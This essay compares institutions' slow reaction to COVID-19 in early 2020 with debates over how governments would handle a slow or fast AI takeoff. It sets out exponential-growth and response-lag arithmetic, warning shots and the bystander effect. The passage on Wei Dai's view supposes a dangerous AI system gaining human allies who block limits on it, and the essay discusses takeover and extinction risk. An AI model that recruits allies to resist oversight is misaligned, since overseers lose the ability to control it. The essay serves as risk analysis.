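# The Early COVID-19 Response as a Test of How Institutions React to Visible Exponential Threats

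## January to March 2020 and the arithmetic of exponential spread

Doctors first noticed COVID-19, a respiratory disease, in Wuhan, a city in central China, in December 2019. The virus that causes it, SARS-CoV-2, passes from person to person, sometimes before the carrier has symptoms, and by the end of March 2020 it had reached nearly every country. For most of January and February, few governments took serious measures against it. Then, over about two weeks in March, many of the others closed schools and businesses, shut their borders and ordered people to stay at home.

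Public health researchers have studied that gap to understand the harm it caused. People who work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence have studied it as a recent case in which a danger grew visibly and exponentially while institutions still had time to act. Their dispute depends on a few dates and some simple mathematics.

### The chronology

Most of the dates below come from two accounts. WHO (2020) is the World Health Organization's day-by-day timeline of its own actions. *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021) is by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the international response after the WHO's member states asked for an outside evaluation. Day numbers count from 31 December 2019.

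| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December | 0 | Wuhan's health commission publishes a notice about a cluster of pneumonia cases; the WHO's China office picks it up |
| 10–11 January | 10–11 | Chinese scientists publish the genome of the new coronavirus |
| 13 January | 13 | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | 20 | Chinese national television confirms that the virus spreads between people |
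| 23 January | 23 | Wuhan goes into lockdown, with 581 reported cases and 17 deaths |
| 30 January | 30 | The WHO declares an international emergency; 18 countries outside China have 98 cases |
| 10 March | 70 | Italy brings in strict national measures; Spain and France follow shortly |
| 11 March | 71 | The WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic; 114 countries have 118,000 reported cases |
| 13 March | 73 | The United States declares a national emergency |
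| 23 March | 83 | The United Kingdom announces its lockdown |
| 31 March | 91 | The world total of confirmed cases stands at 750,890 |

The Panel dates the genome's publication to 11 January, while *Comparing the Scope and Efficacy of COVID-19 Response Strategies in 16 Countries* gives 10 January. Either way, researchers anywhere could work on a test from that weekend, and the WHO published a protocol for one on 13 January.

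Confirming that the virus spread between people took longer. At a press briefing on 14 January, WHO officials called limited human-to-human transmission "certainly possible", and on the same day the organisation tweeted that Chinese investigators had found "no clear evidence" of it. Its Western Pacific office reported evidence of limited transmission on 19 January, one day before China confirmed that the virus spread between people. Meanwhile, large numbers of travellers had been leaving Wuhan because the city had few restrictions on movement before its lockdown.

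On 30 January the WHO declared a Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC), then its highest formal alarm. Its emergency committee of 15 outside experts had met on 22 and 23 January and split evenly over whether to recommend one. Several members thought the evidence was too thin, given that the system had no intermediate level of alert. A week later the committee recommended a declaration. The PHEIC had been in force for 41 days when the director-general called the outbreak a pandemic, a word he chose because he was alarmed by governments' inaction as well as by the spread of the virus.

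On 4 February 2020, China had 20,471 confirmed cases and the rest of the world had 176. By the end of the month 53 countries had cases, and over February and March new centres of infection emerged, among them Lombardy, the region around Milan in northern Italy, and later New York City. On 13 March the WHO director-general said that Europe had more reported cases and deaths than the rest of the world combined, excluding China. *Canada's response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic* cites an International Organization for Migration count of 174 countries, territories and areas with travel restrictions by 23 March. All the case numbers are too low, partly because early testing focused on people who had travelled.

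### Exponential growth and doubling time

An outbreak grows exponentially when the number of new infections each day is proportional to the number of people already infected. If each carrier passes the virus on at a steady rate, twice as many carriers produce twice as many new cases, and the total doubles over and over in the same interval. That interval is the doubling time. With N0 infections at the start and a doubling time of d days, the number after t days is

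N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

The exponent t/d is the number of doublings that fit into t days. The outbreak is twice its original size after one doubling time, four times after two, and 1,024 times after ten. Exponential growth can also be slow, as when a quantity doubles every fifty years.

*Exponential growth* (2020), an explainer from the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM) in Oxford, estimates the doubling time of confirmed British cases in the month before the lockdown of 23 March. Britain was then testing hospital patients but had no community testing. The running total was 11 on 23 February, 47 on 29 February and 12,647 on 23 March. The Oxford team plotted the logarithm of the total against the date, which turns exponential growth into a straight line. Dividing the logarithm of 2 by the slope of the line gave a doubling time of 2.76 days (0.693 / 0.251). The fit was imperfect, and cases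 were dated by when they entered the statistics, some time after infection.

A minister reading the same table on 29 February would have seen that the total had risen by an average of six cases a day over the previous six days. At that rate, there would have been about 185 cases on 23 March. CEBM starts with about 50 cases and doubles them every three days, which gives 12,800 on 24 March. The actual count passed 12,000 a day earlier. Four more doublings, in less than two weeks, would have meant more COVID-19 admissions than the National Health Service had beds, of which there were over 100,000. The country took action, and admissions did not reach that level.

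The minister cannot easily read a doubling time from small numbers. *The dangers of allowing exponential growth* (Yates, 2021) follows a later variant of the virus, Delta, through British laboratories in the spring of 2021. They sequenced two cases on 20 March, 18 a week later, then 60, 186 and 369, and 735 by 1 May. The first two counts imply a doubling time of a little over two days, but Yates, a mathematician at the University of Bath, describes the trend as a doubling every week. In his judgement, it was too late to stop Delta by the time the trend was plain. Delta then made up 12% of sequenced cases, and by mid-July it made up 99%.

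Doubling time also depends on how people behave and which population is counted. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response gives a doubling time of 2.68 days for the United States in the first week of March 2020. Worldwide, confirmed cases passed 100,000 by 7 March and a million by 4 April. Tenfold growth is 3.3 doublings, so the global total was doubling only about every eight days. The global figure understates how fast cases could grow in a country at the start of its outbreak, because the world total included China, where the lockdown and other measures had already cut transmission sharply.

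### The cost of a delay

Suppose infections double every three days and a government delays a measure by a week. By the time it acts, infections have grown by a factor of 2^(7/3), or about 5. If it waits two weeks, the factor is 2^(14/3), or about 25, because the second week multiplies infections by 5 again. Each day of delay increases infections by about 26%.

The next table shows that the factor is very sensitive to the doubling time. The first row is close to the British and American rates of March 2020, and the last matches Yates's figure for Delta.

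| Doubling time | 7 days' delay | 14 days' delay | 28 days' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 days | × 6 | × 36 | × 1,300 |
| 3 days | × 5 | × 25 | × 650 |
| 7 days | × 2 | × 4 | × 16 |

Under simple assumptions, these factors apply to the whole wave as well as to the day the measure starts. Suppose new daily infections double every d days until the measure takes hold, then halve every h days. If i is the number of new infections on the turning day, roughly i × d / 0.69 infections occur before it and i × h / 0.69 after it, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. The total is proportional to i, so a week's delay that makes i five times larger also makes the whole wave five times larger. If d is 3 days and h is 12, four-fifths of all infections come after the turning day, so cumulative totals keep climbing for weeks even when the measure is working.

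Both steps assume that nothing else changes during the delay. If people start to avoid one another before any order, the doubling time lengthens while the government waits, and waiting does less harm than the table implies. This may have mattered a good deal in the first weeks of 2020, and it is one source of disagreement over how much lockdowns would have achieved if imposed earlier. Growth also slows once a large share of the population has had the virus, but that hardly mattered at that stage.

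### Response lag

Response lag is the time from a usable warning to effective action. Calculating it requires deciding which event was the first usable warning, which measure was the first effective one, and how fast the threat was growing in between. The lag in days is the difference between the two dates. Dividing it by the doubling time gives the lag in doublings, and 2 raised to that number is the factor by which the threat grew during the lag.

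The starting date for measuring the delay is open to argument, since each candidate has drawbacks. On 31 December, a public notice reported a cluster of pneumonia with no known cause. By 20 January, a new virus had been confirmed to spread between people, and on 30 January there was also a formal international alarm. If the lockdown of 23 March counts as the effective action, Britain's delay was 83, 63 or 53 days, depending on the starting date. Italy's, counted to its measures of 10 March, was 70, 50 or 40 days. Wuhan locked down 23 days after the public notice and three days after spread between people was confirmed. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response cautions against reading these numbers with hindsight, since officials faced what it calls "radical uncertainty" about a new disease. It still judges February to have been a lost month, which implies that the warning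 was good enough to act on by 30 January.

The same delay can look quite different when measured in doublings instead of days. The record supports a count of doublings only for the last part of Britain's 53 days, because for some of that time the country had only a few known cases and no measured local growth rate. Dividing all 53 days by a doubling time of 2.76 days, to get 19 doublings, would overstate what is known. From 23 February to 23 March the confirmed total rose from 11 to 12,647, a little over ten doublings in 29 days. About 70% of that increase came in the final week, as the total was still 3,657 on 16 March, seven days before the lockdown.

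### Slow takeoff, fast takeoff and warning shots

Writers on AI use "takeoff" for the change from AI having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. In a slow takeoff, AI transforms the world over years, and people can see weaker systems before the dangerous ones arrive. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from modest to overwhelming capability in days to months. Other definitions use different timescales. The research group AI Impacts quotes an earlier scheme by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Most people in the COVID-19 debate use "slow" for what Bostrom would call moderate.

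Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a more exact test. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year; at 3% a year, output takes some 23 years to double. In a slow takeoff, then, the world economy would grow at a startling rate for years before the most extreme phase, an intermediate period that a fast takeoff lacks. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) thought the slow version more likely because he expected someone to work out how to build a slightly worse version of a powerful system before anyone builds the real thing. Even a slow takeoff could be alarmingly quick. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose model is the subject of *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs,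 weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them.

A warning shot is a harmful but survivable event that shows a larger danger to be real. Some definitions are narrower. *Warning shot*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, reserves the term for a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk by making people more concerned about future catastrophes, and uses "warning sign" for any event that raises concern. *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* (Kokotajlo, 2020) sets a stricter test, under which the event must change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who had been sceptical or dismissive. One commenter replied that COVID-19 would probably fail that test as a warning about pandemics that threaten human survival. Under definitions like these, an event counts as a warning shot only if people react to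 it, so a warning shot that everybody ignores is a contradiction. The broader definition leaves open whether anyone heeds the warning, and COVID-19 might be evidence on that question.

AI researchers argue about early 2020 because many had hoped that a slow takeoff would be safer. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, listed the expected advantages in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020): institutions could learn from experience with weaker systems, act on warning signs, and agree in good time that there was a serious problem. She argued that the pandemic had offered all three advantages and that most of the world's institutions had used none of them. COVID-19 is the most recent large test of that hope, and the comparison has since spread beyond specialists. *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), an essay by the head of an AI company,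 opens by asking readers to think back to February 2020. Other researchers accept the dates but doubt that they show how institutions would respond to a slow takeoff. Britain's confirmed cases doubled ten times in the 53 days from the PHEIC to lockdown, but 53 days would be less than 4% of a four-year takeoff.

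## The pessimists' argument: a visible threat was ignored

The pessimists do not dispute that a slow takeoff would give institutions more time than the virus did, but they doubt that institutions would use it. Krakovna made this case in May 2020 in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, which she labelled "fairly speculative". She examined three hoped-for advantages of a slow takeoff and argued that, unless institutions improve, nobody should expect one to turn out well by default.

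### Experience, warning signs and consensus

Krakovna grants that governments learned some useful lessons from SARS, which a related coronavirus caused in 2003, but she thinks those lessons did not carry over because the new virus had different properties. People could pass it on without symptoms, so screening only for sick travellers would miss some carriers. This was public knowledge by 24 February, when Michael Osterholm and Mark Olshaker contrasted the new virus with SARS, MERS and Ebola on this point in a New York Times opinion piece. CIDRAP (2020), an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, quotes the piece. Krakovna expects a similar difficulty with AI, since a safeguard that works on a weaker system may fail on a more general one.

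Krakovna points out that Western countries had at least a month, while the epidemic spread in China, to stock up on protective equipment and expand testing, and most did neither. Experts had also predicted a coronavirus outbreak for years, yet most governments had not built up medical supplies. She reasons that if governments neglect cheap precautions against a tangible and widely recognised danger, they are unlikely to do better with a risk that is harder to picture and understand.

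Agreement also came late, with people still dismissing the virus as "overblown" or "just like the flu" in March 2020. A government that wanted to act in time therefore had to act before there was a consensus and risk looking hysterical. Krakovna noticed that people who played down the virus often seemed like prudent sceptics, while those who wanted early action seemed to be panicking. She expects the same with AI, where people can keep calling each advance "not real AI", and the danger can keep looking overblown, until it is too late to deal with it.

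Critics replied that a crisis lasting weeks looks more like a fast takeoff. In the discussion under her post, Krakovna partly agreed. She had first drafted the comparison with a takeoff lasting months. She now said that what governments did once the virus was an apparent threat bears mostly on that medium speed, while how ready they were before 2020 bears on a slow takeoff. This puts more weight on the empty stockpiles than on the time lost in February, because governments had years to fill them and had several smaller epidemics as reminders. She added that she was not very confident in the analogy overall.

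She concludes that, without more competent institutions, it is unclear whether the extra time in a slow takeoff would make it much safer than a fast one. Rapid change might replace weak institutions with better ones, but it might also break the old ones before replacements form. Her conclusion does not imply that disaster is certain at either speed.

In a later comment, after the Omicron variant appeared, Krakovna said she still endorsed the analogy. Britain had delayed its lockdown against the Alpha variant because politicians did not want to "cancel Christmas", although by then everyone knew that early lockdowns worked better. Canada and Britain had banned travel to keep Omicron out when it was already spreading at home. Nobody could blame either mistake on the "radical uncertainty" of early 2020, so they are better evidence of a persistent weakness than the first delay. She also cited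 the absence of any significant new effort to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. The AI researcher Nate Soares later built his own argument on this point. But she thought governments had generally responded faster to Omicron than to the original virus. This gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least on threats like those they have met before, and that they could learn from accidents with narrow AI.

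### Politics and human allies

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, thought Krakovna was not pessimistic enough. He drew another lesson from the pandemic, that AI risk will become politicised and a dangerous AI system will easily find human "allies" who help to prevent an effective response. Political division can help a virus spread, but unlike a virus, an AI system can also earn money for a company or win votes for a party. Either would then have a reason to resist limits on the system, whether or not it was seeking allies.

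Dai concluded that "more competent institutions" would have to mean large reforms of democratic politics. Many people already work on political dysfunction, so someone would have found and applied any easy fixes. Krakovna had been pessimistic only if institutions failed to improve, and Dai dropped that condition. He had been pessimistic before COVID-19, and the pandemic mostly gave him a more detailed picture of how coordination fails. Krakovna answered that the pandemic had changed her views only slightly too, and was "mildly surprising" given what she already thought of institutions. She suggested that powerful but not fully general AI might help improve institutions, though she was unsure how well that would work.

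In *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, looked back over the whole pandemic and expected a middling response to AI. The writer thought that misinformation would spread as soon as AI affected politics, and that policies needing highly competent governments, such as a ban on general AI, would fail. Once general AI existed, it would be impossible to get rid of, much as the virus soon became impossible to eradicate. But the writer also thought that people worried about AI gave too much weight to the worst outcomes, including extinction, because crises usually end somewhere in the middle. One reader objected that this offers no comfort if humanity dies in the median outcome as well as in the worst one.

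### The smoke-filled room

In 2017, three years before Krakovna's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offered an explanation of why people sit through a visible warning. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* is about AI that could match people across the whole range of mental work (AGI). It starts with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who pretended to be unconcerned responded only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody responded, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough.

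Yudkowsky thinks that when there may be a fire, each person is afraid of looking panicky, so they act calm and glance at the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm ends the deadlock by creating common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about the possible fire and knows that everyone else knows. He considers smoke under a door stronger evidence of fire than an alarm, since so many alarms are false, but people respond to the alarm because nobody will think them foolish for it.

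He argues that no event short of AGI itself will do this for AI, because people will be able to explain away every earlier sign. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned much more about how far a machine can get in chess without general methods than about progress in AI. Insiders also misjudge how close a breakthrough is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Some leading researchers have said they would be convinced that AGI is near if, for example, they could see how to build it with their current tools, but by then it would be nearly too late.

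Yudkowsky also proposes a "law of continued failure", which holds that a country careless enough to protect its citizens' bank accounts with nine-digit numbers will not become competent after someone exposes a hundred million of those numbers. A country that could learn from such a shock would not have made the mistake in the first place.

The experiment is weaker support for this account than it looks. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 participants in studies of whether people step in during an emergency. The presence of others reduced intervention by 0.35 standard deviations on average, a moderate effect. It was smaller when people perceived the situation as dangerous, and larger when the bystanders were actors playing passive roles instead of ordinary participants, as in the arrangement that produced the 10% figure. Most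 of these studies also concern helping somebody else, not protecting oneself.

It also matters why the students didn't act. Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, notes that Darley and Latané leaned towards a different explanation from Yudkowsky's, that people fail to see the smoke as dangerous when others seem relaxed. If the obstacle is embarrassment, someone only has to make it respectable for people to act on what they privately believe. But if people misread the danger, officials who called the risk low in February 2020 may have meant it, and they needed better judgement more than permission to act.

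Grace doubts that alarms matter as much as Yudkowsky thinks. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, the participant who sat with actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was ringing. She thinks people usually escape danger through accumulating evidence, discussion and a few individuals who risk embarrassment early. Fear of looking silly slows this process but does not stop it. Concern about climate change and the ozone layer grew this way, and she describes concern about COVID-19 as coming in waves, with no moment of near-universal agreement. She suspects that when alarms do work, it is often because an authority decided in advance that people must leave.

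The PHEIC is a useful test of the disagreement because it was designed as a global alarm, yet most governments did little for another month or more. A pessimist can take this as worse news than Yudkowsky's argument, since even an alarm did not bring quick action. It also supports Grace's view that a signal achieves little without an authority that can make people act, which the PHEIC lacked.

### The virus as smoke

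Jacob Falkovich, who writes the blog Putanumonit, applied the experiment to the virus in *Seeing the Smoke* (2020), published on 27 February, before the outcome was known. He told readers that they now had permission to prepare. In his view, most people held back because they feared being seen taking precautions before it was socially acceptable.

He supported this with a list of dates. By 2 February Chinese cases had reached 17,000, while American stocks were at a record high. On 13 February the news site Vox ran a story mocking people in Silicon Valley for worrying. Four days later, Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how markets ought to react to an obvious looming pandemic. Most people who answered thought markets should show alarm, saw that they did not, and trusted the markets over their own judgement. Falkovich sold a tenth of his shares and bought respirators and beans.

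He also blamed a failure to grasp exponential growth. If a patch of lily pads doubles every day and covers a lake on day 48, it covers half the lake on day 47 and a sixteenth on day 44. Many people asked when it covers half the lake answer day 24. Psychologists use the term "exponential growth bias" for the tendency to project growth as closer to a straight line than it is. Falkovich put the doubling time of cases outside China at five days, close to the six that the WHO's counts for 30 January and 4 February imply. His figure of 60% daily growth inside China seems too high, because cases rose from 581 on 23 January to 17,000 on 2 February, or about 40% a day.

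Falkovich credited the rationalist community, a movement to improve reasoning, with teaching people to notice signs of danger. One of his readers thought the community helped mainly by providing company, because people find it much easier to dissent when even one other person does. A later reviewer of the post searched The New York Times for February 2020 and found that the paper was already describing a coming pandemic by the last week of the month. This suggests that Falkovich's warning came at about the same time as the news coverage, although his call for people to act was more direct. When he shared the post on LessWrong, the commenter Sammy Martin called the outbreak partly a test run for a genuine existential risk.

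Aaronson (2020), a computer scientist, had recognised the exponential curve but was too afraid of ridicule to adequately warn a friend who wrote to him on 4 February. He apologised to her at the end of March in *On “armchair epidemiology”*, after her parents had caught COVID-19. This fits Yudkowsky's explanation better than Darley and Latané's, though one case is not enough to show which was more common.

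Nearly six years later, Shumer placed AI in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID-19. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reported a heated debate among entrepreneurs, investors and researchers. Shumer's argument differs from Krakovna's. He attributes public calm largely to people judging AI by free versions that are more than a year out of date, and he advises individuals to use the tools, save money and adapt before others do. He runs a company that sells AI writing software, so he has a commercial interest in this advice.

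Shumer also writes about February 2020 with hindsight. People remember that month because the sceptics turned out to be wrong, and forget the months before scares that faded. A reader of Falkovich's post objected at the time that Ebola had grown exponentially for a while and then levelled off. Falkovich published his prediction before he knew the result, so his post is better evidence that the danger was visible than any account written afterwards.

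### The argument in numbered steps

The pessimists rarely write their inference out in full. Put together from Krakovna, Dai and Yudkowsky, it runs as follows.

1. By the end of January 2020 the threat was legible: public evidence was good enough to justify precautions. This is an empirical claim about the record.
2. Useful action was affordable. This is empirical too, though it includes a judgement about which costs are worth paying.
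3. Most institutions still failed to act in time. This is empirical once someone has fixed a standard for "in time".
4. They failed because of lasting traits, such as fear of overreacting and dependence on consensus, which will still be there when advanced AI arrives. The part about causes is empirical but hard to test, and the part about the future is a forecast.
5. AI will be at least as hard to handle as the virus, because the danger is less tangible, the signs are easier to dispute and some people will profit from it. This is a forecast, and the record of 2020 cannot establish it.

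From these steps the pessimists conclude that institutions will probably waste the warnings of a slow takeoff as well.

The claims that the threat was legible and that acting was cheap hold better for some actions than for others. Masks, test kits and laboratory capacity were cheap, so even weak evidence justified buying them. Closing schools and businesses was very expensive and needed stronger evidence. Krakovna chose her examples well, since she criticised governments for neglecting supplies and testing. Falkovich also recommended cheap measures, a month of food and disinfectant wipes for about $100. The argument is weakest when it treats the absence of an early lockdown as the same kind of failure.

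The claim about lasting traits matters most, because it determines how the delay would change in a longer takeoff. If governments need about two months to understand a threat and organise a response, a takeoff lasting years leaves them plenty of time. If they wait until action is no longer embarrassing, the delay can last as long as people can argue about the signs. Yudkowsky expects arguments about AI to last almost until the end, and he thinks extra years would add little safety.

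### How far one case can move a forecast

Dai and Krakovna both reported that the pandemic had changed their minds only a little, and simple probability shows why that can be reasonable. Suppose a person is comparing two hypotheses, that institutions usually waste legible warnings and that they usually use them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, works on the odds between the two:

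new odds = old odds × P(failure in 2020 | institutions usually waste warnings) / P(failure in 2020 | institutions usually use them)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If institutions that usually waste warnings would fail in 90% of cases like early 2020, and generally sound ones would still fail in 45% because the disease was new, the ratio is 2. If sound institutions would fail in only 10%, the ratio is 9. The table gives the revised probability that institutions usually waste warnings. The numbers are illustrative.

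| Belief before the pandemic | After, with a ratio of 2 | After, with a ratio of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 69% |
| 50% | 67% | 90% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% |

Someone who was already as pessimistic as the bottom row barely changes their estimate, which matches Dai's account of himself. People who began as optimists and think competent institutions would almost never have made such mistakes change their estimates the most. Yudkowsky's law of continued failure amounts to that belief about institutions, so anyone who accepts it should choose a high ratio. Krakovna's observation that governments reacted faster to Omicron is evidence against the law.

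The forecast about AI should move less than it does in the table, because the responses to pandemics and AI may not share a cause. For example, the ratio of 2 raises a 50% forecast to 67%. For someone who sees only a 50% chance that the same traits govern both responses, the forecast rises to about 58%.

Almost every government faced the virus, but their decisions were not independent, because governments watched one another and relied on much of the same information. Their responses therefore provide less evidence than the same number of separate cases would. The pessimists' own explanation makes this problem worse. If each government failed to act because the others had not acted, all those failures together provide little more evidence than a single failure would.

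## The opposing argument: governments reacted fast, and some reacted well

Krakovna's critics accept that COVID-19 is evidence about AI, and most agree that governments responded to the virus too late. They disagree with her about what those governments would do with more time, and about whether the typical government is the right one to look at.

### A lag of two months

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Krakovna that most institutions took action in about two months, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. He assumed that this was too slow for COVID-19, but thought it would be more than fast enough for AI, because he expects a takeoff in which people have several years to make the relevant decisions. He repeated the point in June 2020 in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research. There he also questioned the analogy, because he expects fewer novel problems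 from AI and thinks people can prevent dangerous AI in a way that they cannot prevent pandemics.

An outbreak that doubles every three days doubles 20 times in two months, but two months is only a twenty-fourth of the four-year economic doubling in Christiano's slow takeoff. AI systems may improve much faster than the economy grows, in which case governments would have less time to react than this comparison suggests.

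Shah's estimate fits the lags of 50 days for Italy and 63 for Britain, counted from 20 January. Showing that governments would also take about two months to respond to a slower threat is harder. Ministers may have acted in March only because the epidemic had become bad enough to frighten them, so the lag may have depended on the speed of the virus. If each of the ten or so doublings before Britain's lockdown had taken a week, ministers waiting for the same total would have acted after 71 days. If each had taken a year, they would have acted after about ten years.

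Shah thought AI would probably bring no moment of crisis like March 2020, so warning signs might not speed up decisions, or might lead to action on something other than extinction risk. Outside a crisis, policy moves slowly. In a later debate about warning shots, a participant who works on institutional reform said that campaigners normally allow six to ten years for a significant law. One example was an eight-year, $100 million campaign that helped win Medicare, the American public health insurer, the power to negotiate drug prices. The participant was urging patience, but on that timetable a four-year takeoff would be over before the law passed.

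Shah thought it quite likely that institutions had failed on a massive scale in 2020. Another participant expected AI regulators to keep using the one tool they knew, as the US Food and Drug Administration had supposedly done. Shah answered that institutions might also try terrible policies, notice the problem and fix them. He was prepared to defend a probability of extinction in a slow takeoff below 80%, and probably below 50%, because people could agree not to build powerful AI if making it safe proved impossible. This is a modest claim, since many pessimists could accept a figure of 45%.

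Shah also remarked that humanity had cut deaths from COVID-19 to a fraction of what they could have been. Anyone who simply extrapolates from the pandemic to AI should therefore expect people to suffer some pretty bad effects but avert extinction. He does not accept this reasoning himself. He offered it in reply to people who extrapolate from a list of civilisation's failures, and it works as a reply because both sides are extrapolating from the same event. On its own, the argument depends on an estimate of how many people would have died without any response, which nobody could observe. It also assumes that partial success is worth having. That is true of a virus, where preventing most deaths saves most of the people at risk, but a safeguard that stops a hostile AI system most of the time might save nobody.

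### Sleepwalk bias

Four years before the pandemic, Stefan Schubert argued in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016) that forecasters often underrate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster. Karl Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do nothing to prevent a bloody revolution. Schubert thought forecasters make this mistake because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it, and because they confuse predicting a disaster with warning of what will happen if nobody acts. A confident prediction can also alarm people into preventing the disaster it predicts.

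Schubert presented this as one reason to worry less about existential risk, and said other reasons might outweigh it. He accepted that people sometimes sleepwalk into disaster, and thought this more likely when the danger arrives too fast, when it is uncertain or hard to observe, when voters have more immediate concerns, when countries are in conflict or leave the work to one another, and when the problem is technically harder than people first thought. His examples of dangers that are hard to observe were the 2008 financial crisis and, possibly, AGI. AI could therefore be an exception even if sleepwalk bias is common.

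Sammy Martin, who had called the outbreak a test run in February, independently reached a similar view in *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (June 2020), which collected early forecasts that had turned out too gloomy. By his account, behavioural scientists advising the British government were nearly certain that too few people would obey a strict lockdown, but compliance exceeded their expectations. On 19 March the economist Robin Hanson warned against high hopes for governments that copied only a few surface features of Chinese policy. Two months later, New Zealand and Germany had copied some of those features and suppressed their first waves. Tara Kirk Sell, a health security researcher, said she had had little faith that stay-at-home orders were possible in the United States.

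Some of the gloom came from bad medical data. On 1 March Wei Dai predicted that half the world, about 3.9 billion people, would catch the virus and that 190 to 760 million would die, which implied a death rate of 5–20%. At a death rate of 1%, the same number of infections would mean 39 million deaths. Early data had suggested that 10–20% of infected people needed hospital care, whereas Martin later calculated a rate of 2.3% for Britain. Martin recognised this problem, but replied that bad medical data could not explain why people had also been wrong about what governments would do and how many people would be infected. That was a fair reply in June 2020, though later waves infected many of the people whom the first measures had protected.

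Martin thought that governments and individuals reacted to imminent danger more strongly than he had expected, but planned ahead as badly as he had expected. He named this pattern the Morituri Nolumus Mori effect, Latin for "we who are about to die don't want to". Foot traffic fell sharply before lockdowns began, and even in places that never locked down. If people become careful when cases rise and relax when cases fall, an epidemic can hover around a reproduction number of 1, the level at which each carrier infects one other person on average.

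How much this reaction achieves depends on how fast the threat spreads. Martin put the reproduction number at 3 to 4 when nobody takes precautions and at 0.6 to 0.8 under the European lockdowns, so the combined response removed about four-fifths of transmission. The same response would have cut a reproduction number of 2 to 0.4 and quickly ended the outbreak, but it would have cut a reproduction number of 8 only to 1.6, and cases would have kept growing.

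Schubert agreed that Martin's account matched his own. When Martin asked whether he had made any forecasts in advance, Schubert quoted an economist friend who had applied the idea to COVID-19 on 9 March. The friend expected most rich countries to avoid "that much mortality", but only because of drastic measures. Those measures came within two weeks. The mortality forecast is too vague to score, and by 2022 the United States had recorded about 3,000 deaths per million people. The friend also cautioned that economists often make the opposite mistake, because many of their models assume that people fully anticipate the future.

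Martin could imagine a slow takeoff following the same course. The warning signs would grow for a couple of years while most people ignored the experts. Then everyone would suddenly demand restrictions on AI, either just before the crisis or when it was too late. One reader thought even this was too hopeful, because people had stayed at home during the pandemic to protect themselves. An individual has no comparable way to hide from a dangerous AI system. Self-protection could explain why individuals reacted strongly while most governments did little in January and February.

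### Differences between governments

The critics' other main argument is that some governments did well. Taiwan and New Zealand had both eliminated community transmission by early August 2020, according to the University of Otago (2020). Krakovna herself had noted in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* that governments varied a lot in how well they acted on warning signs.

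Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, built an argument on this variation in 2022. Christiano had just written, in a list of his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky, that even with a consensus about the risk from AI, there was a good chance the world would respond in a totally unproductive way. Kulveit agreed, but he also saw a decent chance of a somewhat productive response. He thought early responses to COVID-19 had ranged from highly incompetent in the United States to quite competent in Taiwan, and that Australia, Czechia, Vietnam, New Zealand and Iceland had also done mostly sensible things early. He put the gap between a median early response and a good one at one to two standard deviations. He concluded that failure was not overdetermined, because a realistic change in circumstances could have led to a sensible response.

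If the quality of responses follows a bell curve, about 16% of some 195 governments, or roughly 31, do at least one standard deviation better than the median, and about 2%, or roughly 4, do at least two better. Kulveit named six, though he was not trying to list them all. His estimate was an impression, and he gave no data for it.

Responses varied within countries too. *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early?* points out that Santa Clara County in California declared a local health emergency on 10 February, 32 days before the national declaration, and San Francisco declared one on 25 February, 17 days before it. Both preceded Falkovich's call to prepare. A declaration does not slow a virus by itself, but these local officials did not wait for national leaders to raise the alarm.

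Kulveit listed five things that he thought had made the difference, and said how he expected each to apply to AI.

| What made the difference in 2020 | Kulveit's expectation for AI |
|---|---|
| Someone with a good understanding of the problem becomes an adviser when politicians panic | Could go better than it did with COVID-19 |
| Previous experience with SARS | Irrelevant |
| Trust in institutions, relative to trust in the wisdom of one's neighbours | Could develop in either direction |
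| Technological capacity | Could go better than it did with COVID-19 |
| The government's ability to do many things in a short time | Could develop in either direction |

Another commenter objected that the variation offers little hope if the good responses came from advantages that governments will not have with AI. Taiwan's experience supports this objection. In the Berggruen Institute's *Former Taiwan premier offers lessons*, the former premier says SARS prepared the public to accept tough measures and left hospitals better trained. But SARS cannot explain the early responses of New Zealand, Iceland or Czechia, which had hardly any cases in 2003.

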